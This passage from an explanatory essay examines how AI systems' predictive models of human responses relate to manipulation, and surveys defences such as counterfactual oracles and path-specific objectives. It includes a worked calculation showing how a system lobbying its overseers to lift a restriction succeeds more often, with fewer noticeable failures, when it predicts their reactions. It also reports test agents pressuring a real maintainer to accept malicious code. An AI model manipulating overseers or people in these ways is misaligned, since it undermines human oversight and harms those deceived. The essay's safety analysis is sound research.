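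Safety can also depend directly on a contingent model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives the example of a driverless car that hands control back to its driver. The car has to allow for how long people take to react to the handover, so it must model how they respond to its own action. A rule against contingent models would also prohibit this precaution.

Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He mostly accepted that knowing little about people would prevent a system somewhat more capable than them from successfully turning against them. He didn't expect this protection to last as systems became much more capable, because a system with goals in the real world would have a reason to learn about the people who could get in its way, and could do so quickly. At that point he would be more afraid of the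 physics system, because nobody would have trained it to do what people want.

Both men doubted that a system without human models could do enough to prevent others from causing a catastrophe. Garrabrant thought the probability was small but not negligible, and high enough to justify research. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to turn a solution to a technical problem, such as building things atom by atom, into a good future for people. Shah's preference for physics over sales doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, because developers would only have to choose among uses of AI that already exist.

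### Manipulation without a contingent model, and contingent models without manipulation

A system can manipulate people without a contingent model of their behaviour. A program that phones people and plays a recording from "your bank" can cheat them without predicting anything. The person who wrote the script probably did predict how victims would react, but the program contains only the resulting script. Nobody has to predict this if the script comes from blind selection, such as trying many random scripts and keeping the one that brings in the most money.

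A contingent model matters most when a system can't afford to fail. Suppose a system sends its overseers messages to get them to remove a restriction. A message chosen at random works 1 time in 100, and each failure has a 10% chance of making the overseers shut the system down. The probability that it succeeds before they do is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.09.

If a contingent model lets it choose messages that work half the time, the probability is

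0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.91.

A good prediction can work on the first attempt, without the failures that trial and error produces and that overseers can notice. This is the strongest reason to connect contingent models with catastrophic risk in particular. But a system can also fail earlier, where nobody objects. For example, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned which users would reward harmful advice before interacting with any real ones.

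A contingent model isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Honest teachers and careful drivers also need one, and a system that has one may never use it to choose its actions.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

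A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues point out that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained network could, with tiny probability, produce a perfectly manipulative message, and a trained one may never learn to manipulate even if doing so would increase its reward. They still expect incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

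A system has *intent* if it acts as part of reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They make no claim here about the system's mind or moral status. Under one definition they review, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. When the result is a change in what a person does, foreseeing it requires a contingent model. They also suggest checking whether a system changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions on people change, which is similar to the tests in the section on choice.

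Influence is *covert* if the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. They think manipulation probably requires covertness. How much a person has to know is less clear, since most people who know they are using a recommendation system don't understand how it works.

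Deciding what counts as harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed that changes people's politics, the comparison could be with a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the result could differ for each. Some changes of belief are clearly improvements. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, cites a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for months.

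The table applies the four criteria to some simple cases.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harmful | Contingent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's software tests false claims such as "only two left" and keeps the one that sells most | Yes | Not in the software | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| A tutor plans the order of maths exercises to help a pupil who asked for help | Yes | Yes | No | No | Needed to plan |
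| A chatbot earns commission and plans each reply to make a customer buy an unsuitable loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needed to plan |
| An untrained network happens to print a misleading medical claim | No | No | Yes | If someone acts on it | No |

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, so that nobody has to decide what is harmful. This would count a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises as manipulative, though Carroll and colleagues observe that such a system would be useless if it didn't try to change what pupils believe. Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem, because a system would then count as manipulative even if it tried a harmful message only once, at random, during training.

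The distinction matters mainly for intent. A system with no contingent model of a person can't plan how to change that person's behaviour by predicting their response to its actions. It can still have an incentive to change their behaviour, and it can still influence them covertly and harmfully.

### Agents that put pressure on a software maintainer

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents under test had pressured a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer refused.

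The agents' behaviour is good evidence that a current system can try, without anyone's approval, to influence a real person in pursuit of a task, but weak evidence that the system predicted the maintainer's reaction. Language models learn from text in which people pressure someone who is holding up a task, so an agent could repeat that tactic without working out how this maintainer would respond.

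The maintainer's refusal doesn't show whether the agent had a contingent model, because an agent with one might have wrongly expected the maintainer to give in, or might have correctly predicted a 5% chance of success and tried anyway because it had nothing to lose. Testers could check by running the test from the section on choice with a simulated maintainer. They would tell the agent either that pressure usually works on this person or that pressure makes refusal certain, and see whether the agent applies pressure in both cases.

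### Scoring only predictions that nobody reads

Several proposals are meant to limit what a system gains from predicting how people will respond to it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle might still choose an answer that comes true because it was given, or one that persuades its users to give it more power.

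Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. Someone asks the oracle to predict a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it produces an answer *o*.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This happens rarely, and they call it an erasure, E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

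The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. Since the reward is always zero when people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the prediction. To find it, the oracle may need to predict what investors and customers will do, but not how they would respond to its answer. The reward therefore calls only for a non-contingent model of its readers. The oracle may still have a contingent one.

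The main cost is that the predictions can be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would have made 6 therefore made

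0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

when the oracle correctly predicted what would happen without publication. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle had no reason to give it. In training, its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones, which would be wrong by 30% of the original profit even with perfect training.

This is sometimes what people want. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail and engineers repair it in response, the prediction was useful even though it turns out to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions that ask an oracle to identify future risks. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so a real answer doesn't have to go unread.

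In the original design, the oracle learns only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. A machine must also be able to check the outcome without anyone having read the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people have to be prepared to test the treatment after an erasure. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer, rather than what would happen if nobody read an answer.

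Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose from a short list of safe answers. This limits how much the oracle can influence people but doesn't remove the reward for doing so. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle, but an oracle that chooses between two company names can still make its prediction come true if investors buy shares in whichever company it names.

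### Ignoring effects that run through the person

A system that acts repeatedly, such as one that recommends articles, can't keep its actions secret. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing such a system's objective so that it gets no credit for effects it produces by influencing the person. This generalises the change described in the section on training, where developers based a system's reward on a user's original opinions.

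They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to influence deliberately for the worse. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method has four steps:

1. The designers decide what is delicate.
2. They choose a default way for the system to behave, such as recommending articles at random.
3. They estimate how the delicate part would develop under the default.
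4. They score each action as though the delicate part had developed in that way, whatever the action really does to it.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. Pushing therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path.

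If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. It responds to changes in the person's position but isn't rewarded for causing them. It also doesn't help the person out of the river, because its reward doesn't include that. Similarly, an article recommender with this objective could detect that a user had become interested in gardening, but it would have no incentive to cause that interest.

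Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated recommendation site that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, where users always become more interested in whatever topics they see. Systems with the new objective changed users' preferences more slowly than ordinary ones and were about as accurate. Training took less than 15% longer.

But preferences still changed, and some of the change happened even with random recommendations. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and say that it is hard to prove. Suppose the articles a user finds most interesting also make him more extreme. A system that selects interesting articles will then make him more extreme without any incentive to do so.

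The estimates can also be difficult to make. When effects build up over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure what the method needs, so designers have to use a simulation or make further assumptions. They also have to choose the default, which raises the same question as the definition of harm does, about what the user would otherwise have come to believe. Someone also has to decide which influences are unwelcome. If the designers of the maths tutor treated everything a pupil believes as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching.

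The experiments with the oracle and the recommender used small networks in worlds whose rules the researchers had written. They confirm that the objectives change what training rewards, but they are weak evidence about a large language model that has already learned a contingent model of people from its training text, because neither method removes that contingent model.

### Withholding information about people

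A more drastic approach is to prevent a system from learning about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Withholding this information could also encourage honest answers. If people grade a system's answers, it can earn high grades by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say, and predicting is harder if it knows little about people.

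It is hard to keep information from an AI system. A system that sees tools, buildings or computer code can infer something about whoever made them, and a system that answers graded questions learns from the grades. The more capable a system is, the more it can infer from a few clues. A safety plan that depends on keeping certain facts secret from a system therefore gets weaker as the system improves, which is when people would need the plan most.

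Developers could try to check for leaks by having a second program search the system's internal activity for facts about people, and then train the system until the search fails. But to recognise such facts, the second program has to learn what people are like, and it could then answer correctly from that knowledge alone. If developers limit what the program can learn, the system may keep the information in a form too complicated for the program to find.

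A milder version would withhold only evidence of how people respond to what others do. A system that designs transit networks could then be given passenger numbers but no conversations. It could still learn a non-contingent model, but a contingent one would be harder to learn. But passenger numbers would still show how people responded to past fare increases, which the system needs to know to design a good network.

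Some current research is moving in the opposite direction. *Quo Vadis?* places Centaur in a line of work on general models of human thinking. *HumanLLM* (2026) trains language models to imitate people more faithfully, including their biases and their tendency to obey authority. It warns that such a model may be better at exploiting people's weaknesses, and advises against using it for political messaging, automated negotiation or dealing with customers. The reasoning behind this warning is sound, although the warning is not a test result. A model that accurately simulates how people give in to authority can also predict which appeals to authority will work.
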